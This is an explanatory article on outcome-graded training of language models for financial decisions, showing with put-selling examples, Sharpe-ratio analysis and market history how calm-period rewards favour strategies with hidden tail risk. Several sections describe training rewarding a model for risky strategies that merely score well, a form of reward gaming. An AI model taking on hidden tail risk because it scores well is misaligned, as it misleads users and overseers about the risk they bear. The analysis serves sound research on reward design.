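# Outcome-graded rewards and hidden tail risk in financial strategies

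## Grading financial decisions by their results

Outcome-graded training teaches a language model to make financial decisions by scoring each decision on its result. The model proposes a trade, a portfolio or a forecast. Once the result is known, a program turns it into a grade, and training makes decisions with high grades more likely. This grade, such as the realized profit of a trade, is called an outcome label. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models this way on share prices and prediction-market questions.

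Grading by results works poorly for strategies that almost always earn a little but occasionally lose a great deal. Over a calm window, a period of collected results with no severe market loss, these strategies show only gains. They carry hidden tail risk, an exposure to a rare, large loss that has not yet appeared in the results.

### The put-selling example

Suppose an investor chooses each month between two actions. Holding cash earns 0. Selling put options, a form of insurance against a fall in share prices, earns 1 with probability 99% and loses 150 with probability 1%. The expected value of a month of selling is

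0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51.

Cash is the better choice by about half a unit a month, but selling puts will usually have the better record. If the months are independent, the chance of 24 months without a loss is 0.99²⁴, or 79%, and the chance of 60 such months is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. Selling puts is therefore more likely than not to beat cash in every month of a two-year comparison, or even a five-year one.

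The perfect record also does not show how large the rare loss will be. If that loss were 50 instead of 150, selling puts would earn 0.49 a month on average and would be a sensible business. The two versions produce identical results until the first bad month, so a record without one cannot show whether the loss is above or below 99, the point at which the strategy breaks even.

A put option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, the strike price, for a set period. The seller of the option collects a fee, the premium, at the start, and must buy the shares at the strike price if the buyer asks. The *Investor Bulletin* on options from the SEC, the US securities regulator, uses a share trading at $72 and a put with a strike price of $70. The premium is $2.20 a share, or $220 for the usual contract of 100 shares. If the share is at $75 when the option expires,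 the buyer has no reason to use it and the seller keeps the $220. If the share has dropped to $60, the seller must pay $70 each for shares worth $60, and loses $780 after counting the premium. The seller can make at most $220, but would lose $6,780 if the share fell to zero. Traders call collecting premiums to insure others against large price moves "selling volatility".

Bonds can have the same payoff shape. A company that owes an amount K will repay K if its assets, A, are worth at least that much, and otherwise its lenders get only the assets. Lenders receive the smaller of K and A, which equals K − max(K − A, 0), the payoff of a safe bond minus that of a put option on the company's assets. Culp, Nozawa and Veronesi (2014), in *Option-Based Credit Spreads*, credit this insight to the economist Robert Merton and apply it to imaginary companies whose only asset is the S&P 500 share index.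 One such company owed 800 and another 1,150, both due in December 2009. The index stood at about 1,102 then, so the first company's lenders got the full 800 and the second company's lenders got only about 1,102. Until the due date, the extra interest on the riskier bond corresponds to the option premium.

Investors who want extra interest often face a rule that limits how much risk they may take but measures that risk coarsely. Reaching for yield means choosing the highest-paying assets the rule permits, which carry more risk than the rule measures. Becker and Ivashina (2015) studied this practice among American insurance companies in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*. Regulators required these insurers to hold $0.30 of their own capital for every $100 of corporate bonds rated from AAA down to A−. Becker and Ivashina point out that bonds within that range can differ greatly in credit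 risk. An insurer could therefore switch to the riskiest bonds in the range and collect more interest without changing its capital requirement.

### Measures of return and risk

Investors have several standard measures for judging a record. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, so it rewards gains that arrive steadily. Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to the following low. Expected shortfall, also known as CVaR, is the average loss in the worst given percentage of cases, say the worst 5% of months. In the put-selling example every one of them depends on whether the window contains the bad month:

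| Measure | Under the true odds | In a window with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly result | −0.51 | +1 |
| Standard deviation | 15.0 | 0 |
| Monthly Sharpe ratio | −0.03 | no finite value: a gain divided by zero |
| Largest drawdown | at least 150 once the loss arrives | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of months | a loss of 29.2 | a gain of 1 |

The last row shows expected shortfall, which is designed to capture large, rare losses. The worst 5% of months consist of the 1% with a loss of 150 and another 4% with a gain of 1, so the average loss is 29.2. If the data contain no bad month, the formula averages only gains.

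Real prices produce similarly flattering results. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated what a hypothetical fund would have earned by selling puts on the S&P 500 from 1992 to 1999. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index, and it lost money in only 6 of 96 months. Such a strategy has infrequent but extreme losses, which standard deviation summarizes badly. More data would help, but Lo calculated that estimating the probability of an event that occurs in 5% of years, with a standard error of one percentage point, would take 475 years of observations.

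Exposure, or beta, is how much a position gains or loses when the whole market moves by one percent. A position with an exposure of 1.5 gains 1.5% when the market rises by 1%, and investors may mistake that gain for skill. Exposure can change with the direction of the market. In data from 1996 to 1999, Lo found that an index of hedge funds investing in emerging-market shares had an exposure to the S&P 500 of 0.16 when the market rose and 1.49 when it fell. A researcher with data only from rising months would have judged those funds almost independent of the market.

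A common shock is one event that moves many assets, and therefore many outcome labels, at once. For example, investments that had seemed unrelated fell together when Russia defaulted on its government debt in the summer of 1998. Lo models this with funds whose returns are mostly independent noise, plus a shock that hits all of them with probability 0.001 in any period. If the shock's variance is ten times that of the noise, the correlation between two funds is about 91% in a period when the shock hits but just under 1% over all periods, so ordinary statistics on past returns would show little sign of the danger.

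When graded decisions are correlated, the number of labels can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. A thousand puts sold in the same calm month produce a thousand labels, but all of them depend on whether the market crashed that month.

### Outcome labels and their forms

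The most direct label is the realized return. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick Chinese shares from daily news. They graded each pick by its return over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300 index and trading costs. This label keeps the size of a gain or loss. They acknowledge that a positive return may come from luck, and they add a check on whether the model's reasoning fits the news it was given. Other projects also combine market results with other criteria. The reward in *Trading-R1* (2025), for example, also depends on the structure and evidence of the written analysis.

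A second form records only whether the model got the direction right. *FinSMART* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2026) had a model read news articles and judge each as positive, negative or neutral for a company's shares. A correct direction earned +2.0, the opposite direction −1.5, a correct "neutral" +0.1, and a missed move or false alarm −1.0. To count as a move, a share had to rise and beat the S&P 500 by more than half a percentage point, or fall and trail it by more than that. Fixed amounts are useful because raw returns are so noisy that they can destabilize training. But a wrong "positive" loses 1.5 points whether the share falls 2% or 60%. On that scale the put-selling example would score 0.99 × 2.0 − 0.01 × 1.5, or about +1.97 a month, even with the crashes in the data. A longer window would not help, because the label leaves out the size of the loss.

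A label can also be a preference between two answers. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had models write two forecasts for each question and ranked them by closeness to what happened. If the event did not occur, a forecast of 4% beat a forecast of 8%. The models then trained on these preferences and became more accurate overall. But if the true chance of a crash is 1% a month, a forecast of 0.1% beats the correct one in 99 months out of 100, and the preference label does not show how much worse the 0.1% forecast was in the remaining month.

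Scoring probability forecasts handles this better. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the same formula to live questions once they resolve. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the 1% crash, a forecast of 1% has an expected penalty of 0.0099, and a forecast of zero has one of 0.0100. The 1% forecast scores better by only 0.0001, and only on average over periods that include crashes. In months without a crash, the forecast of zero has no penalty, while the 1% forecast loses 0.0001 each month.

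### From label to training

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to use these labels to shape a model's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025) follows the standard textbook in defining it as an agent learning to maximize its cumulative reward by taking actions in an environment. For a language model, the action is a written answer and the reward is a number. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. A reward of 1 has the same effect whether the answer was a careful judgment or a lucky gamble, because the number doesn't include the reason for the result.

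Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The algorithm samples several answers to one prompt, scores each, and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, within limits on how far each update can move the model. Suppose a model gives eight answers in a calm month of the put-selling example, six for selling puts and two for holding cash. Selling puts scores 1 and cash scores 0, so the average is 0.75. Selling puts is 0.25 above the average and cash is 0.75 below it, so training shifts the model toward selling puts. The original version of GRPO also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which can shrink the influence of a rare large loss.

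Sun and colleagues say that comparing answers within a group is useful in finance because it removes the general trend of the market, so the model learns to choose among shares. The comparison removes whatever affects all the answers equally, but not the effect of differences in market exposure. If the market rises by 2%, a portfolio with an exposure of 0.5 gains 1% and one with an exposure of 1.5 gains 3%. The group average is 2%, so the riskier portfolio still finishes one percentage point above it. Subtracting the return of the index gives the same result. GRPO can therefore reward exposure in a rising market even though every answer faced the same conditions.

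Some people hide tail risk on purpose. Lo describes selling puts with strike prices far below the market price as a familiar trick of unscrupulous fund managers who want an impressive record quickly. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers against catastrophes, take the same kind of risk openly, and they know the likely losses and set capital aside for them. A training run can arrive at the same position without anyone intending to deceive or knowing the likely losses. The engineers may sincerely believe that they are rewarding skill, and the model needs no concept of deception to repeat what scored well.

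### Three separate questions

Whether outcome grading leads models into hidden tail risk depends on three questions, which call for different kinds of evidence.

Probability theory and market history can show whether the labels mislead, without any language model. Experiments on graders can also show this, because a person or model reviewing a decision may correct a misleading result or may have outcome bias, the common habit of judging decisions by how they turned out.

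A misleading label does harm only if the training algorithm acts on it and the model has a risky option to learn. Other terms in the reward may outweigh the profit, and a model that can only classify a news story as positive, negative or neutral cannot sell a put.

High profits in a calm test period cannot show whether a trained model is taking hidden tail risk, since skill and hidden risk both produce them. Researchers have to examine what the model holds or follow it through a severe loss, and a list of holdings may not be enough. Lo constructed a second imaginary fund that owned no options. It bought more of a stock when the price fell, partly with borrowed money, and sold when the price rose, in amounts that reproduced the results of a sold put. In one week the stock dropped from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund's holding grew more than fivefold. To someone reading the weekly positions,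 this would have looked like an ordinary strategy of buying on dips.

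## Why results from one calm period mislead

Suppose a developer collects results from selling one put a month on each of 500 assets for 24 months. This gives 12,000 outcome labels, each with the same odds as in the put-selling example. If crashes hit the assets independently, about 120 of the labels will record a crash. The average label will nearly always be within 0.3 of the true value, −0.51, so cash will correctly rank above selling puts.

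Now suppose that each market shock strikes all 500 assets in the same month. The expected number of crash labels in a two-year window is still 120, but 79% of windows contain none, 19% contain exactly 500, and the remaining 2% contain 1,000 or more. The developer still has 12,000 labels, but only 24 independent observations of whether a shock occurs, and the frequency of shocks determines whether selling puts is a good idea.

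### Correlation that appears only in a crash

Real assets lie somewhere between these two cases. In Lo's model of a rare common event, the return on fund i in period t is

Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢΛₜ + IₜZₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here αᵢ is a constant, Λₜ is the ordinary movement of the market, βᵢ is the fund's exposure to it, and εᵢₜ is noise that affects only this fund. The remaining term is the common shock. Iₜ equals 1 in a crisis, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Zₜ is the size of the shock and is the same for every fund. Lo sets βᵢ close to zero for each fund, because many hedge-fund investors want returns that do not depend on the market.

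The correlation between two such funds is the variance they share divided by their total variance. In normal periods they share almost nothing, so the correlation is about 0. In a crisis they share the shock, which has ten times the variance of the noise, and 10/(10 + 1) gives the 91% mentioned earlier. Over all periods, the shock contributes only p times its variance. With p = 0.001, the correlation is

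(0.001 × 10)/(0.001 × 10 + 1) = 0.01/1.01 = 0.0099.

Lo calculates that the shock's variance would have to be about 100 times that of the noise to lift this figure to even 10%.

A correlation of 0.0099 looks harmless, but it matters a great deal when there are many labels. The average of N results with variance σ² and correlation ρ between each pair has a variance of (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). The effective sample size is therefore

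N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies this formula to repeated answers from a language model and points out that the result can never exceed 1/ρ. With Lo's correlation, that limit is 101. Under that correlation, 10,000 labels from one date are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and a million more from the same date would add the equivalent of about one more.

The table applies the formula to the developer's 500 assets, treating the months as independent of each other.

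| Correlation between assets | Effective labels in one month (500 collected) | Effective labels in 24 months (12,000 collected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 12,000 |
| 0.0099 | 84 | 2,020 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 24 |

To use this correction, the developer needs the correlation ρ, which a calm window can't measure correctly. Without a crisis, Iₜ is always zero and the measured correlation is about zero, so the developer would treat all 10,000 labels as independent. The developer has to get ρ from other periods or from an assumption about crashes.

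Even 100 is too high for this purpose. Most of the variance in Lo's model is noise, which averages out across many funds, and the formula includes that benefit. But one date provides only one observation of whether a crisis occurred, however many funds there are. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a set of yes-or-no events always turns out all yes or all no. A thousand such events are no more useful than one for finding the best forecaster.

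Labels can also overlap in time. Sun and colleagues use ten-day labels, so the labels for two picks made one trading day apart share nine days. A crash in those nine days would hit both labels, and a calm spell makes both picks look better than they are.

### How long the record would have to be

More assets do not supply more crashes, so the developer needs more time. Lo's figure of 475 years comes from the standard error of an estimated probability, √(p(1 − p)/T), where T is the number of periods observed. For an event with a yearly probability of 5% and a standard error of one percentage point,

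T = (0.05 × 0.95)/0.01² = 475.

After all those years, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 3% to 7%.

Detecting the loss in the put-selling example takes somewhat less time, but still far more than any developer has. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 150, selling puts breaks even if the monthly chance of a crash is 1 in 151, or 0.66%. The true chance is 1%. The developer needs about 3,470 monthly observations to put the estimated chance two standard errors above break-even. Collecting them from 500 assets would take seven months if crashes hit each asset independently, but it takes 289 years if a single shock hits them all.

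Analysts can estimate the chance of a large loss from the mean and variance of returns if they assume that returns follow a normal distribution. The mean and variance are much easier to estimate than the frequency of crashes. Lo warns that the extra precision depends entirely on the assumption, and that hedge-fund returns are skewed and have many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. A variance estimated in a calm period would also be based only on calm months.

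A clean record does count as some evidence of safety, and it is possible to say how much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for safety tests in which an AI model gives no harmful answer to any of n prompts. Take two hypotheses, a high rate of harm p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀. A clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the high rate by

((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ.

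Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% and finds that, if trials are roughly independent, 138 clean trials halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If each trial is a month and the harm is a market crash, that takes 11.5 years and 38 years. Two clean years multiply the odds by only 0.89. Someone who counted all 12,000 labels as independent trials would multiply them by about 6 × 10⁻²⁷ and feel certain that crashes were rare.

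### Unbiased on average, wrong in each window

A fair objection is that realized returns are unbiased, because their average over many windows equals the true expected return. Grading decisions by realized returns should therefore be right on average, without guessing at crashes that have not happened.

The premise is correct, but one training run covers only one window. In the put-selling example, a two-year window without a crash averages +1 a month. A window with one crash averages (23 − 150)/24, or −5.29, and more crashes make the average worse. The true value of −0.51 is an average across these windows, and no single two-year window has an average close to that.

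A window that contains a crash can produce the opposite error. Suppose the rare loss is 50, so that selling puts earns an average of 0.49 a month. Over two years with one crash, the average is (23 − 50)/24, or −1.13. A model trained on those labels would learn to avoid a profitable strategy, or to buy puts at a price that loses money in the long run. Making sure the training data include a crash does not solve the problem, because the crash then appears at several times its true frequency.

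Developers usually keep the runs that performed best, so these errors don't cancel out over many runs. Selecting the best runs introduces a bias even if each run is unbiased on its own. If a developer tries five separate two-year windows and keeps the model with the highest profit, there is a 99.95% chance that at least one window has no crashes, so the winner will almost certainly be a put seller with a perfect record.

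Lo shows how large this effect can be even without hidden tail risk. Imagine n funds whose managers have no skill. Each fund's performance score, like a Sharpe ratio, is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An investor looks only at the best fund.

| Number of funds | Average score of the best | Standard deviation of the best score | Score the best exceeds 97.5% of the time |
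|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.96 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The best of 30 worthless funds scores 2.04 on average. The winner's score also varies less as the number of funds grows, so the winner looks more dependable as well as more skilled. Hedge fund databases have a similar bias because most drop funds that have closed. For a language model, the candidates might be training runs, saved versions from one run, or different reward formulas.

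Lo's funds differ only by luck, but if some candidates sell put options and others hold cash, every seller will beat every cash holder over a calm period. Picking the best performer from that period will therefore always select a strategy with tail risk.

Trading signals chosen because they did well in one period can do worse in the next, as a test of language models on financial news shows. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, trained a model on news and returns from 2024 and 2025, chose among signals and filters using the last two quarters of 2025, and held back the results for January to July 2026 until they had fixed their plan. The correlation between the model's readings and the day's share price moves fell from 0.065 in the final quarter of 2025 to 0.020 in the 2026 test, which is too low to tell reliably from zero. In a further exploratory analysis,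 they picked the market conditions in which trading had worked best in 2025, with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8, but trading in those conditions also failed in 2026.

Part of that decline could come from changes in the market between the two years. Dehkordi and colleagues also recorded every variant they tried and judged strategies by a deflated Sharpe ratio, which sets a higher threshold when more variants have been tried. This corrects for the luck involved in picking the best of many variants, but it can't correct for the absence of a crash from the data used to test them all.

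### Scores adjusted for risk

An obvious response is to reward return relative to risk. The most common such score, the Sharpe ratio, makes the problem worse in some respects. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which strategy has the highest expected Sharpe ratio when the manager has no ability to predict prices. They divide the future into possible states of the market. State i has a true probability pᵢ and a risk-neutral probability qᵢ, which is the price today of receiving 1 in that state, adjusted for interest. The best return above the risk-free rate in state i is

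xᵢ = m + c(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ),

where m is the strategy's average excess return and c is a positive constant. The ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is highest where insurance is most expensive compared with the true odds. Market crashes are such states, since investors will pay extra for protection against them. The formula assigns the largest losses to exactly those states, so the strategy amounts to selling crash insurance. Its gains have an upper limit, while its losses can be very large.

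A manager can approximate this strategy by selling two kinds of ordinary option. Goetzmann and colleagues take an index with an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5%. Holding the index alone gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. For each unit of the index, the manager then sells 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below the starting price and 0.77 calls (rights to buy the index) with a strike price 12% above it. This raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. Once the index has fallen by more than 12%, the portfolio loses 3.58 points for each further point of decline.

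These calculations use the true odds of every outcome, including crashes. In the put-selling example, the true Sharpe ratio is negative, so enough data would reveal the problem. But Goetzmann and colleagues' strategy earns a positive return on average and would keep its high Sharpe ratio even with unlimited data.

The size of this effect depends on how often returns are measured. With the same index and monthly returns, the best possible strategy raises the Sharpe ratio only from 0.192 to 0.194. The larger danger in monthly data is the short sample. Goetzmann and colleagues note that the measured performance of such a strategy depends crucially on whether an extreme event has occurred yet. Economists call this the peso problem, and they suspect it is present wherever investors reward managers for high Sharpe ratios.

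The Sharpe ratio also discourages unusually large gains, because it counts them as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues tested what would happen if analysts always knew which companies in each industry would do better than the rest, using American shares from 1981 to 1999. The combined portfolio gained 64% in an average year and never had a losing one, but its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 because some years were so much better than others. A manager whose average excess return so far is negative can improve the final ratio by borrowing heavily for the rest of the period. Five years later the same four economists proposed a performance measure designed to resist such manipulation.

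Two strategies with the same true Sharpe ratio can also differ in how deep their losses get. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) simulated several types of strategy over three years, all with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same volatility. In the worst tenth of runs, strategies that sold volatility had drawdowns about a third deeper than strategies with normally distributed returns. A reward based on the Sharpe ratio would be the same for both.

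Another popular score is alpha, the part of a fund's average return that its exposure to a benchmark does not explain. An analyst estimates it by fitting a straight line to the fund's returns and the benchmark's:

fund return = alpha + beta × benchmark return + residual,

with both returns measured above the risk-free rate. The payoff of a fund that sells options is bent, and a straight line fits it poorly. The fund does better than the line when the market moves little and worse when it moves a lot, which can push the intercept, alpha, above zero.

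Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, derived the strategy that produces the most alpha for a given amount of residual risk. It is a variant of holding the index and writing options on it, with more puts than calls. In one of their examples, a version without market exposure makes money when the index's yearly return is between −13% and +17% and loses money outside that range.

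Guasoni and colleagues also find that if option prices match the true volatility of the index, the expected alpha can be substantial but is small compared with the residual risk, so it is hard to tell from luck. With monthly returns on the S&P 500, the alpha would take about 1,803 years to become statistically significant. But options have often been more expensive than true volatility would justify. From 1990 to 2005, S&P 500 option prices implied an average volatility of 19%, while actual volatility was 16%. Guasoni and colleagues calculate that selling options under those conditions can produce a large and statistically convincing alpha without any skill at prediction.

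That alpha may be fair payment for taking a risk that others want to avoid, but it becomes misleading when it is rewarded as evidence of good judgment. Guasoni and colleagues' calculation also assumes that the index follows a lognormal distribution, which assigns little probability to sudden crashes and so makes the alpha look safer than it is.

### Betting everything on one guess

Forecasting contests have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is asked in September 2024 to answer many questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages the two. A reckless one assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly.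 About half the time, the reckless forecaster will be wrong on nearly every question, but the other half it will beat the honest one.

In an example with coins, a hidden fair coin decides whether every coin in a contest has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Before the contest, the correct probability of heads for each flip is one-half. A forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better.

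| Forecast for every flip | Average score if the coins favor heads | Average score if the coins favor tails | Average over both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 heads | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 heads | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 heads | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecast of one-half has the best average score across the two cases, but in each case one of the other forecasters has a higher expected score and, with enough flips, is almost certain to win. Adding questions makes the wrong result more certain because they all depend on the same hidden coin. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but that doesn't prevent the wrong result when only the winner of one contest matters.

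Selling puts is like betting on a much more biased coin. A strategy based on the assumption that there will be no crash wins 79% of two-year contests.

Human contestants take such gambles deliberately. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that tournaments with prizes for the top few places encourage people to report probabilities they don't believe. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) explains that a more extreme forecast lowers a contestant's average score but makes the score more variable, which can raise the chance of winning. A contestant who is already far ahead has the opposite incentive and will make less extreme forecasts.

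Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models gamble in this way, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. But even without deliberate gambling, if many models have different biases, the top-ranked model is likely to be one whose bias happened to match events.

A less accurate forecaster can win by luck even when the events are independent. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while some less accurate ones scored higher because their errors happened to fall in the right direction. The effect weakened when even the best forecasters made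 sizable errors. Aldous cautions that the model treats people's errors as independent, though forecasters who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

A better way of choosing the winner helps somewhat. Frongillo and colleagues study a rule that picks each forecaster with a probability that rises with the score. The top scorer does not always win, which reduces the incentive to exaggerate. They prove that the rule will find a good forecaster if there are enough events, but the number of events needed for this guarantee grows with the square of the number that move together. If events move in blocks of 500, the guarantee needs 250,000 times as many events as it would if they were independent, though fewer might be enough in practice. If one hidden cause affects every event in the contest, the proof gives no useful guarantee.

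Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. The forecast date also has to change, so that a single election does not affect every test. This works well for events that could easily go either way, because a forecaster who bets everything on one side of five evenly balanced elections will be right in all five only 3% of the time. It works less well for rare crashes. If the risk of a crash is 1% a month, five separate two-year periods will all be calm 30% of the time, and selling puts will then have the best record in every period.

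## What happened to option sellers, mortgage models and bond buyers

Researchers can test these arguments against market history by grading past decisions on their results up to some date and then looking at what happened next. Put sellers, mortgage lenders and insurance companies have all left records detailed enough for this.

### Selling puts from 1992 to 1999

Capital Decimation Partners, the hypothetical fund in Lo's study, sold puts on the S&P 500 on each monthly expiry date. The puts had at most three months to run and strike prices about 7% below the index. The fund began with $10 million, and the exchange's collateral rules limited how many puts it could sell. On December 20, 1991, with the index at 387.04, it sold 2,300 contracts with a strike price of 360 for $4.625 a share. Four weeks later the index had risen to 418.86 and the same puts cost $1.125 a share, so the fund had made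 $805,000, or 8.1%.

Over the eight years, the fund earned an average of 3.7% a month, compared with 1.4% for the index. The fund lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36. From May 1994 to July 1998 the fund had 51 winning months in a row. Training a model on monthly results from those four years would not have taught it to avoid the strategy.

The run ended in August 1998, when Russia defaulted. Each month in the table goes from one option expiry to the next, and both investments start at 100 at the July expiry.

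| 1998 | S&P 500, change | Fund, change | S&P 500, value | Fund, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | −8.9% | −18.3% | 91.1 | 81.7 |
| September | −5.7% | −16.2% | 85.9 | 68.5 |
| October | +3.6% | +27.0% | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| November | +10.1% | +22.8% | 98.0 | 106.8 |

The fund lost almost a third of its value in two months, about twice the index's percentage loss, and then recovered faster. It gained 87.3% in 1998, while the index gained 24.5%. Yearly outcome labels would therefore have marked the year of the period's worst crisis as one of the fund's best. Even monthly labels that included the crisis would have favored selling puts, because the fund's Sharpe ratio over all 96 months was 1.94, about twice that of the index.

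How close the fund came to ruin depends on its leverage. In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) define a put seller's leverage as the capital needed to cover the worst possible loss divided by the capital the seller has put up. They estimate that Lo's fund had a leverage of about 7 when it sold its puts, so its capital was about 13% of the value of the shares it had insured. The seller loses nothing on the first 7% of any fall, so a fall of about 20% by expiry would have wiped the fund out. The S&P 500 fell by slightly more than that in a single day in October 1987, a little over four years before the record begins.

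### The same bet in ordinary shares

Lo's second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, imitates a sold put by trading shares. One of its 500 stocks starts at $40, and the fund's trades in that stock reproduce the results of selling a two-year put on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25.

The method is called delta hedging. An option's delta is the amount its value changes when the share price moves by one dollar. Someone who has sold a put gains when the share price rises and loses when it falls, and the gain or loss per dollar grows as the price drops toward the strike price. A trader can copy this position by holding the number of shares that gives the same gain or loss per dollar, and adjusting that number as the price moves. If the price keeps falling, the trader has the most shares and the most debt when the price is lowest.

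In the week the price fell to $36.50, the fund bought about 27,000 shares with borrowed money. Four weeks later, the price had returned to $39.875 and the fund had sold most of them. A label based on the four-week return would have recorded the purchase as a gain of about 9%. Over the same four weeks, the value of the fund's shares minus its debt rose from −$35,648 to $47,859.

A language model that is allowed to trade shares but not options can still approximate the payoff of a sold put by borrowing to buy more shares after each fall in price. In a market where prices keep recovering, the individual purchases also score well.

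### Hedge funds that behaved like put sellers

Jurek and Stafford found a pattern in the returns of real hedge funds similar to that of Lo's imaginary ones. They used a hedge fund index from 1996 to 2010 and added back estimated fees. After adjusting for market exposure and other standard factors, the funds had an alpha of 7% to 10% a year. Those factors accounted for no more than a third of the funds' returns above the interest rate.

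Jurek and Stafford then tried to reproduce the returns by selling one S&P 500 put each month and holding cash. On January 31, 1996, with the index at 636.02, one version of the strategy sold a put with a strike price of 610 for $2.375 and backed it with $301.78 of capital. A month later it bought the put back for $1.875. The profit was $0.50 on the option and about $1.32 in interest, a return of 0.6%.

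Jurek and Stafford tested put-selling strategies at four strike prices, on average between 4% and 13% below the index, and set the leverage of each so that its average return equaled that of the hedge funds. Because this guaranteed the match in average returns, the evidence that hedge funds sold puts comes from the timing of the losses instead. Both the put strategies and the hedge funds fell in August 1998 and the autumn of 2008, and both were flat after the internet bubble burst. Jurek and Stafford also chose strategies using data up to June 2003 and tested them on data from July 2003 to December 2010. For hedge funds that traded mainly shares, the put strategies again matched both risks and returns better than the standard factors did.

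The match is weaker in calm years. The put strategies missed some of the variation in hedge fund returns between 2002 and 2007. Over the whole period, they explained about half of the quarterly variation, while the standard factors explained 68% to 82%. Jurek and Stafford found that adding the put strategies to those factors did not improve the explanation. Hedge funds may also have had the same losses as put sellers without selling options. For example, funds that bet on company mergers lose money when deals fail, and more deals fail when the stock market drops.

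### When selling insurance is a fair trade

Selling puts can still be reasonable for a seller who, like a reinsurer, knows the possible loss and has the money to cover it. The strategy in the put-selling example loses money on average, but the real market has often paid sellers more.

*Option Strategies* (Santa-Clara and Saretto, 2004) studied S&P 500 options from 1985 to 2002, a period that includes the 1987 crash. For each dollar of puts sold about 45 days before expiry, with strike prices 10% below the market, the seller gained an average of 59 cents a month, and the worst loss was about 20 dollars. Selling a put and a call together, with strike prices on either side of the market price, produced annual Sharpe ratios of up to 1.69. Santa-Clara and Saretto calculated that a cautious investor would avoid selling options only if crashes were two or three times as common as in their data,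 which had one in 17 years. They considered that implausible because the 1987 crash was exceptional even in a record going back to the 1800s, but their estimate of how often crashes happen is based on very few crashes.

A seller earns those returns only if they can hold the position until the end of the month. Exchanges require sellers to deposit collateral, called margin, and demand more when the market moves against the seller. A seller who cannot pay must close the position at a loss, often just before prices recover. When Santa-Clara and Saretto included these margin calls, the Sharpe ratio of the combined put-and-call strategy became negative. They suspected that exchanges required more collateral than the risk justified, but sellers must still provide it.

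Victor Niederhoffer's hedge funds had sold puts on the S&P 500, and when the market fell sharply on October 27, 1997, they could not meet their margin requirements. Their brokers began closing the positions, and Niederhoffer told investors in a letter that the funds had probably lost everything. "We took risks," he wrote. "We were successful for a long time." He believed that one more day might have saved the funds. Lo's hypothetical fund, which sold puts on the same index, gained 4.6% in the expiry month that included October 27. If the strategy had been labeled by the price at the end of that month, selling puts would have counted as a success, even though it had just bankrupted Niederhoffer's funds.

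Investors could also sell volatility through XIV, a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse. It paid the opposite of the daily return on futures linked to the VIX, an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply, and it earned money when markets were quiet. On February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, the VIX rose from about 17 to 37, and XIV lost about 96% of its value. Credit Suisse then closed it.

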